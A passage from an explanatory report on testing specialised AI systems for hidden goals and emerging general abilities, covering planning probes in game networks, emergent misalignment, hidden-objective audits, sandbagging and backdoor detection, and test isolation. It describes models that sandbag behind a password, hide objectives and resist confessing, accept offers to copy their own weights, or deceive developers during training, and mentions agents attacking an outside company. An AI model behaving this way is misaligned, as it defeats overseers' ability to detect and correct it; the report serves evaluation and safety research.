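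For a single decision with m options, the goal-based prediction gives each option d the probability:

p(d) = e^(βU(d)) / (sum of e^(βU) over all the options)

Here U(d) is how well option d serves the goal on average, and β is the system's competence. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the prediction puts more and more weight on the best option. The measure is then:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(d) − log(1/m)]

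The average is over the choices the system actually makes, and the logarithms are natural. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed, and U must account for later steps.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives that choice a predicted probability of 80%. The average log p(d) is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

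The same calculation can separate the chess network's possible goals. Suppose each test position offers two moves. In ordinary positions, one move captures a piece and wins, and the other does neither. In conflict positions, one move captures a piece and loses, and the other wins without a capture. If the network chooses the capture 90% of the time in both kinds of position, its scores are:

| Test positions | MEG for winning | MEG for capturing |
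|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions only | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Half ordinary, half conflict | 0 | 0.37 |

With ordinary positions alone, the two goals explain the network's moves equally well. With the mixture, winning explains nothing.

If the tester used only conflict positions, the score for winning would again be 0.37, because MEG also treats reliably avoiding an outcome as goal-directed. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The tester should therefore report whether the system moves towards the outcome or away from it.

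The result depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. If the network were aiming for something the tester hadn't thought to measure, every score might be low. But any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against calculating a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. They tried the measure only in a small grid world, and expect that it may need too much computation for large systems.

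Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) see a more fundamental problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this particular cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding detail to a goal always produces another goal that fits the same behaviour, and the formulas can't identify the right one. They also show that the standard measures work poorly when several agents respond to one another.

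This criticism seems right about any claim to have found a system's one true goal, but it is weaker against a comparison between two goals that the tester names in advance. The chess developer doesn't need to know the network's exact goal to learn that capturing pieces predicts its moves much better than winning does.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Behaviour can't show whether a system plans, because a large enough collection of habits can look like planning. Researchers have therefore looked for plans inside networks, and the clearest results come from systems that only play games.

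In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on boards of eight by eight squares with four boxes. Nobody had given it a planning procedure or a model of how the game works. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their method had five main steps:

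1. **Choose what a plan would contain.** For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The answer could also be "never".
2. **Train a probe.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations and predicts something from them. The researchers recorded 3,000 games, noted what the agent went on to do, and trained probes to predict this from the activations for each square. They then tested the probes on 1,000 other games.
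3. **Check that the probe isn't doing the work.** The simplest probes had only 160 adjustable weights. Similar probes that saw the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the network must have computed much of the answer itself.
4. **Watch the plan form.** The predictions for all the squares make up a map of arrows. On some boards, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked.
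5. **Change the plan.** The researchers altered the activations that encoded the plan and found that they could steer the agent this way.

The last step matters most because a probe can find information that the network never uses. In that case, changing the information would not affect the network's behaviour.

The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of that network's activations represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. Its weights extend these activations one square at a time, and obstacles suppress them. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found a plan that predicted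 the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. That network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but they studied only the network, which has 109 million weights and chooses a move in a single pass.

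The researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. A weaker network can solve many puzzles from the look of the position, so the remaining ones were more likely to require thinking ahead. They then looked for signs of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

One experiment used activation patching. The researchers changed a detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and chose changes that affected Leela's move a lot but the weaker network's very little. They ran Leela on both versions, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered version into the original. If this changed Leela's move, the activations for that square had held information the network needed.

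The square where the player's later move would land was unusually important. Patching it in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle among those with no obvious role reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

A probe could also predict the later move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. In another experiment, the researchers blocked a single connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. The connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, but removing it reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

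This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult puzzles, but it doesn't show how often the network does so in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that it does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

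#### When the network ignores its own plan

Finding a planner in a system doesn't settle what the system will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network found the winning move partway through and then chose a different one. They collected 8,648 such cases, and the same selection rules gave 23,601 solved puzzles.

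Look-ahead was working normally in these cases. The correct move involved a sacrifice 87.3% of the time, and the network often replaced it with a quiet move. Leela's separate output for the chance of winning gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they altered the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

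This is close to the imaginary chess network that never sacrifices its queen. Training left Leela with a preference for safe play that sometimes overrode the winning move, even though the training target would have put almost all its weight on that move. But playing safe is a good habit in most positions, so these results don't show that the network represents safety as a goal.

#### Planning without generality

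Leela and the Sokoban networks plan, but neither can do anything outside its game. A developer should therefore expect some planning in any specialised system whose success depends on later steps, and shouldn't treat it as a sign of generality. Planning would be more surprising in a system whose task doesn't seem to need it, such as a network that labels proteins. It would also be more significant if the same planning mechanism worked on unrelated tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues got their 2024 network to solve much larger puzzles than it had trained on, but these were still Sokoban puzzles.

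Bush and colleagues also report that plans emerged in their network at around the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. A developer could track this benefit across checkpoints as a sign of planning. Measuring it requires no probes, but it only works in a network that can take a variable number of steps before it answers.

None of these studies shows a network with a goal that its developers didn't intend. A tester who wanted to find one could train a probe to read from an agent's activations where it is heading, then alter those activations to indicate a different destination. If the agent takes a sensible route to the new destination from many different starting points, something inside it works like a goal. If it only takes one odd step, the tester has probably changed an action rather than a goal. The tester would then need situations like the moved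 coin to check whether the goal matches the intended one.

### Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct

Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In the best-known example, described in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

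More recently, O'Brien, Young and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 120 billion weights on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026). The model's average rate of misaligned behaviour was 49% on new questions about these subjects and 41% across six broader tests. The broader tests included questions about its goals, requests it should refuse, and an offer to let it copy its own weights if it ran a harmful database command.

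There are several possible explanations. The model may have taken on the character of a harmful assistant, which then shows in everything it does. Fine-tuning may have damaged its earlier training in how to behave. Or the model may have acquired a new goal, such as causing harm.

The technique O'Brien and colleagues tested provides some evidence. Before the fine-tuning, their model was trained on many invented documents about a special setting in which AI systems may behave badly, although they behave well everywhere else. During the fine-tuning, a marker indicated that the model was in this setting. When the marker was removed afterwards, the model's rates of bad behaviour were only 21% on the narrow questions and 17% on the broader tests. A model that was fine-tuned with the marker but had never been trained on the documents did not improve.

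Both models trained on the same bad advice, so simple damage probably doesn't explain all of the change. What the model had learned about the setting affected how far the bad behaviour spread, which fits the idea of a character or role better but doesn't rule out a new goal. The evidence is also limited because the technique didn't work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and the bad behaviour partly returned when a prompt resembled those used in fine-tuning, even without the marker.

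The researchers also tried a simpler method. During fine-tuning only, they told another model in plain words that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice. This reduced harmful advice more than the special documents did, and reduced broader misalignment about as much.

There is much less reason to expect emergent misalignment in a system trained from scratch on narrow data than in a language model. A language model was trained on text about many helpful and malicious people, so a few thousand examples can push it from one role towards another. A chess network has nothing comparable to draw on and cannot give bad medical advice. Its behaviour might still change within chess. For instance, fine-tuning it on careless endgames might make it play carelessly in openings too.

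Because the hospital's summariser started as a general language model, fine-tuning it on summaries that regularly dismissed serious symptoms might make it careless or worse in other ways. The hospital should ask the summariser and the model it came from the same broad questions, and repeat some of them in the format of a patient record, since misbehaviour may appear only in prompts that resemble the training data. A worse score from the summariser would show that its behaviour had changed, but not that it has an internal objective, because a model can claim to have terrible goals without anything inside it pursuing them.

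### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors search a finished model for objectives without knowing in advance what they are. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it did not reveal when asked, then had separate teams try to identify the objective. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only talk to the model did not.

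This suggests that a developer, who has all of that access, is better placed than an outsider. But the teams knew there was probably something to find. In Taylor and colleagues' blind test for sandbagging, the investigators at first suspected every harmless model. In both studies, researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the models. An objective that emerged by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data for an auditor to find.

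Auditors of language models can also question the model, read its reasoning and search its training documents for suspicious themes. None of this works on a chess network, so its auditor has to rely on testing unusual positions and examining the activations. However, the range of plausible objectives is much smaller for a chess network.

### Whether only inspection could catch an early general component

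Some people who worry about AI risk argue that behavioural tests will always detect general reasoning too late. In their scenario, training produces a small general-purpose reasoning component inside a system that otherwise relies on specialised heuristics. At first this component controls very little, so the system's behaviour hardly changes. By the time the change is obvious, the component may already be dangerously capable. They conclude that the only way to detect it early is to examine the system's internals.

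Supporters of this argument also point out that a behavioural test for real generality is hard to design. Suppose a tester trains a model only on what people knew up to a certain year, then asks it to make later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon afterwards, the model might succeed by combining known ideas that no single person had put together. If they came decades later, only a genius could make them, so a weak general reasoner would fail.

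Overall performance can hide a weak ability, but a tester can look for weak abilities directly, as Breslow and colleagues did with Evo 2, without looking inside the system. A developer could also leave an entire subject out of a language model's training data and see how much of it the model can work out. Passing this test would be substantial evidence that the model is general, though not proof.

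The argument also depends on inspection finding what behavioural tests miss. At present it usually can't unless researchers know what to look for, as even some supporters of inspection accept. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people already know how to write programs that look ahead, and they guessed correctly that the network would store future moves on the squares involved. Bush and colleagues had to decide what a Sokoban plan would contain before they could train a probe to find it. Nobody has a comparable description of a general reasoning component. A probe trained without one would probably pick up the specialised machinery, which is much larger and has a stronger effect on the output.

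Inspection is more important for a system that might deliberately hide its abilities or goals. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable optimiser could learn to behave as its developers want during training while pursuing a different goal. No behavioural test could rule this out, because the system would pass while still pursuing that goal. Like deliberate underperformance, this is mainly a concern about narrowed language models.

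For most specialised systems, it makes sense to search with behavioural tests, then inspect the model's internals to explain the results. If a genome model unexpectedly learns to sort letters, for example, the developer knows what to train a probe on. The probe can show whether the model uses a method that works for any sequence or a shortcut that happens to fit the test. It can also show whether earlier checkpoints that failed the test already contained traces of that method.

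## Checking the test suite and its blind spots

A test suite that finds no new abilities may be missing them. To learn how often this happens, a developer can run the suite on a mix of ordinary copies of the system and planted cases, which are copies with a known side capability. The share of planted cases the suite finds is an estimate of its sensitivity, and the share of ordinary copies it flags is an estimate of its false alarm rate.

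### Planting known abilities

The company with the bacterial genome model could set up such a trial as follows:

1. **Plant the abilities.** Continue training 20 copies of the model on bacterial DNA mixed with examples of a task written in DNA letters. The suite should include some of these tasks, such as sorting letters, but not others, such as adding binary numbers. Otherwise the trial only shows that the suite can find what it already tests for.
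2. **Check that they took.** Using items that the testers will never see, confirm that each copy does its task clearly better than the original model.
3. **Make harmless copies.** Train 20 more copies for just as long on bacterial DNA mixed with meaningless sequences, so that signs of extra training don't give the planted ones away.
4. **Hide the labels.** Give all 40 copies, in random order, to people who had no part in making them and don't know how many are planted.
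5. **Record the verdicts** before anyone reveals the labels.

Taylor and colleagues set similar rules for their blind test of sandbagging. A model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained the password. A harmless model could score at most five points lower on any test than the model it came from. They also decided in advance that success would require the investigators to be at least 90% confident about every sandbagger and no more than 50% suspicious of any harmless model.

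Suppose the genome company's testers find all 20 planted cases. The suite's true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it misses a share m of such cases, the chance of finding 20 out of 20 is (1 − m)^20. This falls to 5% when m is about 14%, so 14% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. The bound shrinks slowly as the number of cases grows:

| Planted cases, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
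|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the testers miss one of the 20, the bound rises to about 22%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a suite that flags none of 20 harmless copies could still have a false alarm rate of 14%.

These bounds hold only for cases like the planted ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained 56 copies of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An automated investigator questioned each copy and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

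With the best tool, the investigator identified the behaviour 58.0% of the time overall, but 86.6% of the time in copies that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. A developer who had planted cases only in that way would have greatly overestimated the tool. The experiment also could not measure a false alarm rate, because every copy had a behaviour to find.

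Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. The genome company should therefore test its whole procedure, including the people who interpret the scores. It should also plant each ability at several strengths. If the testers catch every copy that sorts 80% of sequences correctly but few that sort only 10% correctly, the company learns how weak an ability has to be before the testers miss it.

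A test suite's sensitivity on one kind of model can't be assumed to hold for another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a long US government programme to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Detection methods that worked for image recognition often failed for language, and adapting them took a lot of work.

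The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. So if the genome company's suite flags a supposedly harmless copy, the original model may have an ability that nobody knew about. The company should retest both the copy and the original before counting the result as a false alarm.

### The missing real case

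A trial with planted cases would be more convincing if it also included a real one, meaning a system that was trained from scratch for a narrow, non-language task and then became broadly general. None of the studies discussed so far describes such a system, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since few people have tested whether specialised systems have abilities outside their field.

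The nearest cases are networks that can learn simple rules from examples in their input. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, extended the earlier experiment on the genome model Evo 2 to other kinds of data. They used the same 100 rules for changing strings of eight bits, and wrote the bits as amino acids, coloured pixels, digits or bumps in a curve. As a control, they shuffled the outputs among the examples so that the examples no longer showed the rule. A network that only picks up which outputs are common should do about equally well either way. These are the results for the five non-language models at the largest number of examples each was given:

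| Training data | Right, correct examples | Right, shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Genomes | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Measurements over time | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |

All five networks learned something from the examples, but they got more than half of the answers wrong, and the tasks were all puzzles of one type. The highest score also warrants some caution because the integer sequences that network learned from include problems similar to the test. These networks have a limited general method, which is far from broad generality.

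A network trained on piano music gained only about one percentage point from correct examples, and a chess network gained nothing. The chess result is not strong evidence that chess networks can't learn this way, because that network was about a quarter of the size of the smallest network in the table and saw at most eight examples, which the researchers had to write as knight moves.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test finds. There are no real cases of broad generality in systems of this kind, so nobody can measure a test's sensitivity to it. A developer who claims "95% sensitivity" can only mean that the test found 95% of planted cases. More planted cases would make that figure more precise, but they wouldn't show whether real cases look like planted ones.

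A planted copy that has practised sorting will probably be good at sorting and little else, whereas a network that was becoming general on its own might be slightly better than expected at many things. Suppose such a network beats the controls by 3 percentage points on each of 40 remote tasks, with 200 items per task. The standard error of the gain on a single task is up to 5 points. With a standard error of 5 points, about three of the 40 tasks would show a gain of 10 points or more, but each would have only about an 8% chance of repeating that on new items, so the company would usually dismiss them as false alarms. The standard error of the average over all 40 tasks is less than 0.8 points if the items are independent, so an average gain of 3 points would be clear evidence. The genome company should therefore test the average as well as each task, and should plant some cases with small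 gains in many abilities.

It could also plant a general method instead of a skill by training copies on thousands of small invented rules, each with worked examples, and keeping the suite's own rules out of the training data. If such a copy does well on the suite, it has learned how to learn new rules from examples, at least within that family of rules.

Published models such as Evo 2 can further check the test suite, since nobody planted their ability. If the company's test of new rules can't detect that ability in Evo 2, the test is faulty. Detecting it would prove less, because researchers found Evo 2's ability with the same kind of test. The list of known cases omits any networks whose generality would show up only in a different kind of test.

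I would report the raw results, such as "18 of 20 planted cases found", along with how the company made the planted cases and how strong they were. I would not call this result the suite's sensitivity to generality.

### Covering the space of tasks

Even a suite that finds every planted case tests only a small part of what a system might do. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that tasks can be combined in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through Latin poetry. The number of items needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks can vary.

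The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of scales. ADeLe, the collection of rated questions described earlier, has 18 scales. Suppose a tester divides each scale into three levels (low, medium and high) and wants one question for every combination. Five scales need 3^5 = 243 questions, 10 need 59,049, and all 18 need about 387 million. ADeLe's 16,108 questions could cover at most about 0.004% of these combinations. Some combinations make no sense, but removing them would still leave far too many to cover.

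A tester looking for weak new abilities can leave out most of the combinations, because such abilities will usually show first on tasks that demand very little else. Keeping at least 16 of the 18 demands low and varying the others leaves only 649 combinations. The tester would miss an ability that shows only when three or more demands are high, but weak abilities are unlikely to appear there.

Burden recommends measuring underlying capabilities, as ADeLe does, so that testers can predict results on tasks they haven't tried. If a network solves nearly all mazes up to 10 squares wide and almost none beyond 15, testers don't need to try every maze that is 8 squares wide. This works only if they know what makes tasks hard for that network.

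#### What random sampling can show

Random sampling avoids the exponential growth if the tester can define the set of tasks to sample from. Suppose a program can generate billions of tasks in DNA letters, and the genome model passes none of 1,000 that the company picks at random. With 95% confidence, the model can pass at most 0.3% of all the tasks the program can generate, however many dimensions the tasks have.

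But 0.3% of billions is millions of tasks, and the dangerous or surprising ones might be among them. If an ability shows up in only one task in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of including one. The company would need to sample about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Sampling also misses any task that the program can't generate.

#### What an open-ended search can show

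An open-ended search, in which a language model keeps inventing new types of task, is better at finding rare abilities because it can follow up anything promising. But it doesn't choose tasks at random, so it is harder to say from its results what it has missed.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of task the system can do, including those neither search found. Suppose one search finds 30 kinds, and another, run with a different language model, finds 20, of which 15 were on the first list. The second search found half of the first list. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, the total is about 40. The two searches together found 35, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

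The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same things, which is likely when both language models were trained on similar text. It leaves out any ability that neither model would test. If a search finds nothing, there is no overlap to calculate. Burden makes a similar point about red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. A red team's failure to find a problem doesn't show that there is none.

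### Generality from combining systems

A suite can also miss generality that lies outside the model. Imagine that the genome company connects its model to a language model and a program that predicts protein structures. A user asks in English for a protein of a certain shape. The language model turns the request into a starting sequence, the genome model extends it into several possible genes, and the third program predicts the shape of each resulting protein. The language model then picks the best and tries again. Together they can do a task that none of the three could do alone, even though their weights haven't changed.

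In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed this idea into an alternative picture of advanced AI, which he calls comprehensive AI services. In this picture, general ability comes from a large collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or design. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can extend itself to new tasks without containing any single general agent.

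*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar possibility for groups of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. In its example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a coordinator writes a financial report. The paper warns that a group's abilities could grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator.

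Tests of the individual agents would miss such a jump. A theoretical paper, *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), argues that an operator could cause one by improving only the communication between agents.

Experiments give a more mixed picture of how much coordination helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of language models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Adding agents helped less once a single agent was good at the task, and the extra coordination seemed to hurt performance on tasks that used many tools. Errors also spread more when no central agent checked the work. If the same holds for specialised systems, combining them may matter most for tasks that each does badly alone. But these experiments used general language models, so they don't show what would happen when connecting a genome model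 to a chess network.

A developer should test the assembled system before its first use, and again whenever someone changes a component, a tool, its permissions or the software that coordinates it. If the system keeps a memory, the developer should also repeat the tests after it has been in use for a while, because it may have stored new methods. If outsiders will be able to connect the model to other systems, the developer should test the most likely combinations before release. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because even ten components can be combined in more than 1,000 ways.

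The tests should include tasks that need several components. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. To find out where a new ability comes from, the tester can replace components one at a time with much simpler ones. In the protein example, the company could replace the genome model with a program that extends sequences at random. If the system still handles as wide a range of requests, its breadth probably comes from the language model, and the genome model is no more general than before.

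### How a suite wears out

A good suite gets worse if developers use its results to make choices. Suppose the genome company doesn't want to release a model that seems to be becoming general, so it picks the checkpoint with the lowest score on remote tasks, which will be low partly by luck.

In the earlier four-option test with 1,000 items, guessing gives 25% and the alarm threshold is about 28%. If 20 checkpoints all have a weak ability and a true success rate of 30%, most of them will score above the threshold. But if their scores vary independently, the lowest will average about 27.3%, so the company will usually end up with a checkpoint that passes. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

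Choosing training data by the suite's results can do more damage. If the company removes whatever data raises the score on sorting, the next model may lose the general method behind that score, or it may keep the method and lose only the ability to sort letters written in the suite's particular way. The score falls in both cases. Burden describes the same problem with public benchmarks and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Honest people can cause this just by keeping the changes that make the suite's results look better.

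The company can look for several signs of wear:

- Scores on the old items move away from scores on new items of the same kind.
- A drop in one encoding of a task doesn't appear in other encodings.
- Successive models score just below the alarm threshold more often than chance would explain.
- The suite misses abilities that the company plants in its latest model, although it found similar ones in earlier models.

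The remedy is a second set of tests that outsiders run and the developers never see. In the US backdoor programme, outside teams submitted their detectors, and evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on withheld models. For the genome company, a university group could write new remote tasks and keep the items and encodings secret. The group should run them rarely, perhaps after each major stage of training and before release, and report only whether the model crossed the threshold. Detailed scores would let the developers adjust the model to these tests too.

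If the company changes the model because of a result on held-back items, those items also become less reliable as a test, and the group should write new ones for the next round. Planted cases need the same care. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so results on the other 44 are a fairer measure of how well the tools work. People who have learned which copies were planted can't take part in another blind trial of those copies.

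### Risks of running the tests

Testing a chess network can't do much harm, because its worst output is a bad move. A genome model can't act on its own either, but it may write a sequence that someone could misuse. A copy trained to have a dangerous ability is also dangerous, even if it was made to check a test, so the planted abilities should be harmless stand-ins.

The risk is much greater if the system can run code, send messages or spend money. Elicitation also increases the risk, because testers give the system better tools and may fine-tune away its refusals. For a while, the copy under test may be the most capable and least restrained version in existence. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents can do real damage to an outside company.

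The isolation therefore has to be in place before the test starts. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping groups of agents apart from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would have agents get outside data only through approved channels, and have a person check outputs such as code or payments before they can affect anything real. A tester can apply the same measures to a single system. Simulated websites and bank accounts can replace real ones, and the test machines should hold no passwords that work elsewhere. Unless the test is about cooperation, copies that run at the same time each need their own storage so that they can't pass messages to each other.

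The tester should first try to break this isolation with ordinary software, such as a program that tries every available route to an outside address. The first runs can then use few tools and short time limits, and the tester can add permissions one at a time while someone who can stop the run watches. Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. A system that can't reach the internet may fail a task it could do in normal use, and a language model may detect that the websites are fake. If a more realistic test would require real access, the developer has to weigh what the test might reveal against what the system could do during it, and sometimes should accept a less informative result.

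## Deciding what to do with the results

Deciding how to respond to a surprising score is easier before training starts. A developer who waits until the score arrives will be tempted to explain it away, because by then a pause would waste money and delay the product. Before training, the developer can write down a warning level and a stopping level for each test, along with the action that goes with each level.

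### Setting the two levels

A warning level is a score at which the developer must do extra work while training continues. A stopping level is a score at which the developer must halt training or release until named people decide otherwise.

It makes sense to choose the stopping level first and work out the warning level from it. Suppose the company with the bacterial genome model would want to stop training once the model solves 40% of its remote tasks, such as counting and sorting written in DNA letters. Subtracting the earlier safety buffer of 6 percentage points, which allows for the rise between two tests, gives 34%. The company also subtracts 4 points for chance, which is about two standard errors with 600 items, and 3 points for the training that continues while staff repeat the test, if this takes half as long as the usual gap between tests. The warning level is then 27%. The company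 next checks that harmless systems score well below this level. There is enough room if the best control, such as an untrained network or a simple program, scores 17%, but if it scores 26%, chance alone will often set off the warning. Testing more often would help, because the score would have less time to rise between tests and the company could set a higher warning level.

Some tests need only one level. If the model clearly outperforms public tools on a hazard test, training should stop immediately, because specialists need to examine the model before it gets any better.

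The company's plan might look like this:

| Result | Action | Does training continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote score reaches 27% | Repeat the test within three days, with new items and a second encoding | Yes |
| The repeat confirms the score | Inspect the network and the recent training data, and test twice as often | Yes, but with no new kinds of data |
| Remote score reaches 40% | Pause, then repeat the test | No |
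| Clear advantage over public tools on a hazard test | Pause and limit access to the weights | No |
| Results on plant and animal genes far exceed the forecast | Reclassify the system and test the wider domain | Yes, once the new tests are ready |

If an inspection traces an ability to one part of the training data, the company can leave that part out of later training. This may stop the ability from growing, but the network may keep what it has already learned.

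Restricting the interface is quicker. The company could stop letting users generate sequences and only tell them how likely a mutation is to damage a gene. Users could then no longer ask the model to continue a counting sequence, although a determined user might still use the mutation scores to ask it multiple-choice questions. The ability remains in the weights, so the restriction won't help if the company publishes them.

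A pause needs conditions for ending it, or it will end when people lose patience. The company might resume if outside testers cannot reproduce the score, or if it can restart from a checkpoint that lacks the ability.

Reclassifying the system means accepting that its target domain has widened, then updating its tests, documentation and legal status to match. This is often the right response to a harmless gain. But developers could also use it to avoid a stopping level, so someone outside the project should have to approve it.

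### What an alarm or a clean result means

How far a result should change the developer's mind depends on how likely a real case was beforehand. Suppose the developer puts the chance that a training run like this one will produce a serious side capability at 2%. The test suite detects 80% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless runs, counting one overall verdict per run. In 10,000 such runs, the results would be:

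| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 runs with an alarm, 160 are real cases, so an alarm raises the chance of a real case from 2% to about 25%. About three in four alarms are still false, because harmless runs are much more common. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.4% (40 in 9,350).

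The general formulas, with p for the chance beforehand, s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate, are:

chance after an alarm = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

chance after a clean result = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If the suite detects only 30% of real cases, a clean result leaves the chance at 1.5%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from it. Sensitivity estimates come from planted cases, which may be easier to find than real ones, so the developer should repeat the calculation with a much lower sensitivity.

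The 2% is a guess too. A developer might choose a lower figure for a network that predicts one city's temperature and a higher one for a large model trained on varied data. With 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, the results are:

| Chance beforehand | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |

If the company repeats the test and the two results are independent, a second alarm would raise the chance from 25% to 84%. But if half of the false alarms come from a flaw in how the company writes the tasks in DNA letters, those alarms will return every time it uses the same encoding, and a second alarm would raise the chance only to about 33%. The company's plan therefore includes a second encoding as well as new items.

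### The cost of each mistake

A false alarm leaves computers idle, takes up staff time and delays the system's release. It may also delay something useful, such as a better way to find harmful mutations. If false alarms are frequent, people stop taking alarms seriously. The consequences of a miss depend on what the system can do. A chess company might be embarrassed for a few weeks, but a biology model could cause serious harm to the public if it helps someone make a weapon.

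Let F be the cost of pausing when the system is harmless and M the cost of carrying on when it is not. If a pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real case is greater than:

F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless two-week pause costs the genome company $200,000 and missing a real case costs $5 million. The company should then pause if the chance of a real case is above 3.8%. With the 2% starting probability and 80% sensitivity, it should pause after an alarm and continue after a clean result. Cheaper actions, such as inspecting the network, can make sense at much lower probabilities.

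By the same formula, a suite with 80% sensitivity can affect the decision to pause only if a miss is between about 3 and 230 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less bad than that, the company should carry on even after an alarm. If it is worse, the company should pause even after a clean result, because the remaining 0.4% chance of a real case is still too high. With 30% sensitivity, the range shrinks to between about 8 and 67 times.

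A company may pause even after a clean result because its tests aren't good enough for the risk. It then needs more sensitive tests, or a design less likely to produce the ability being tested for.

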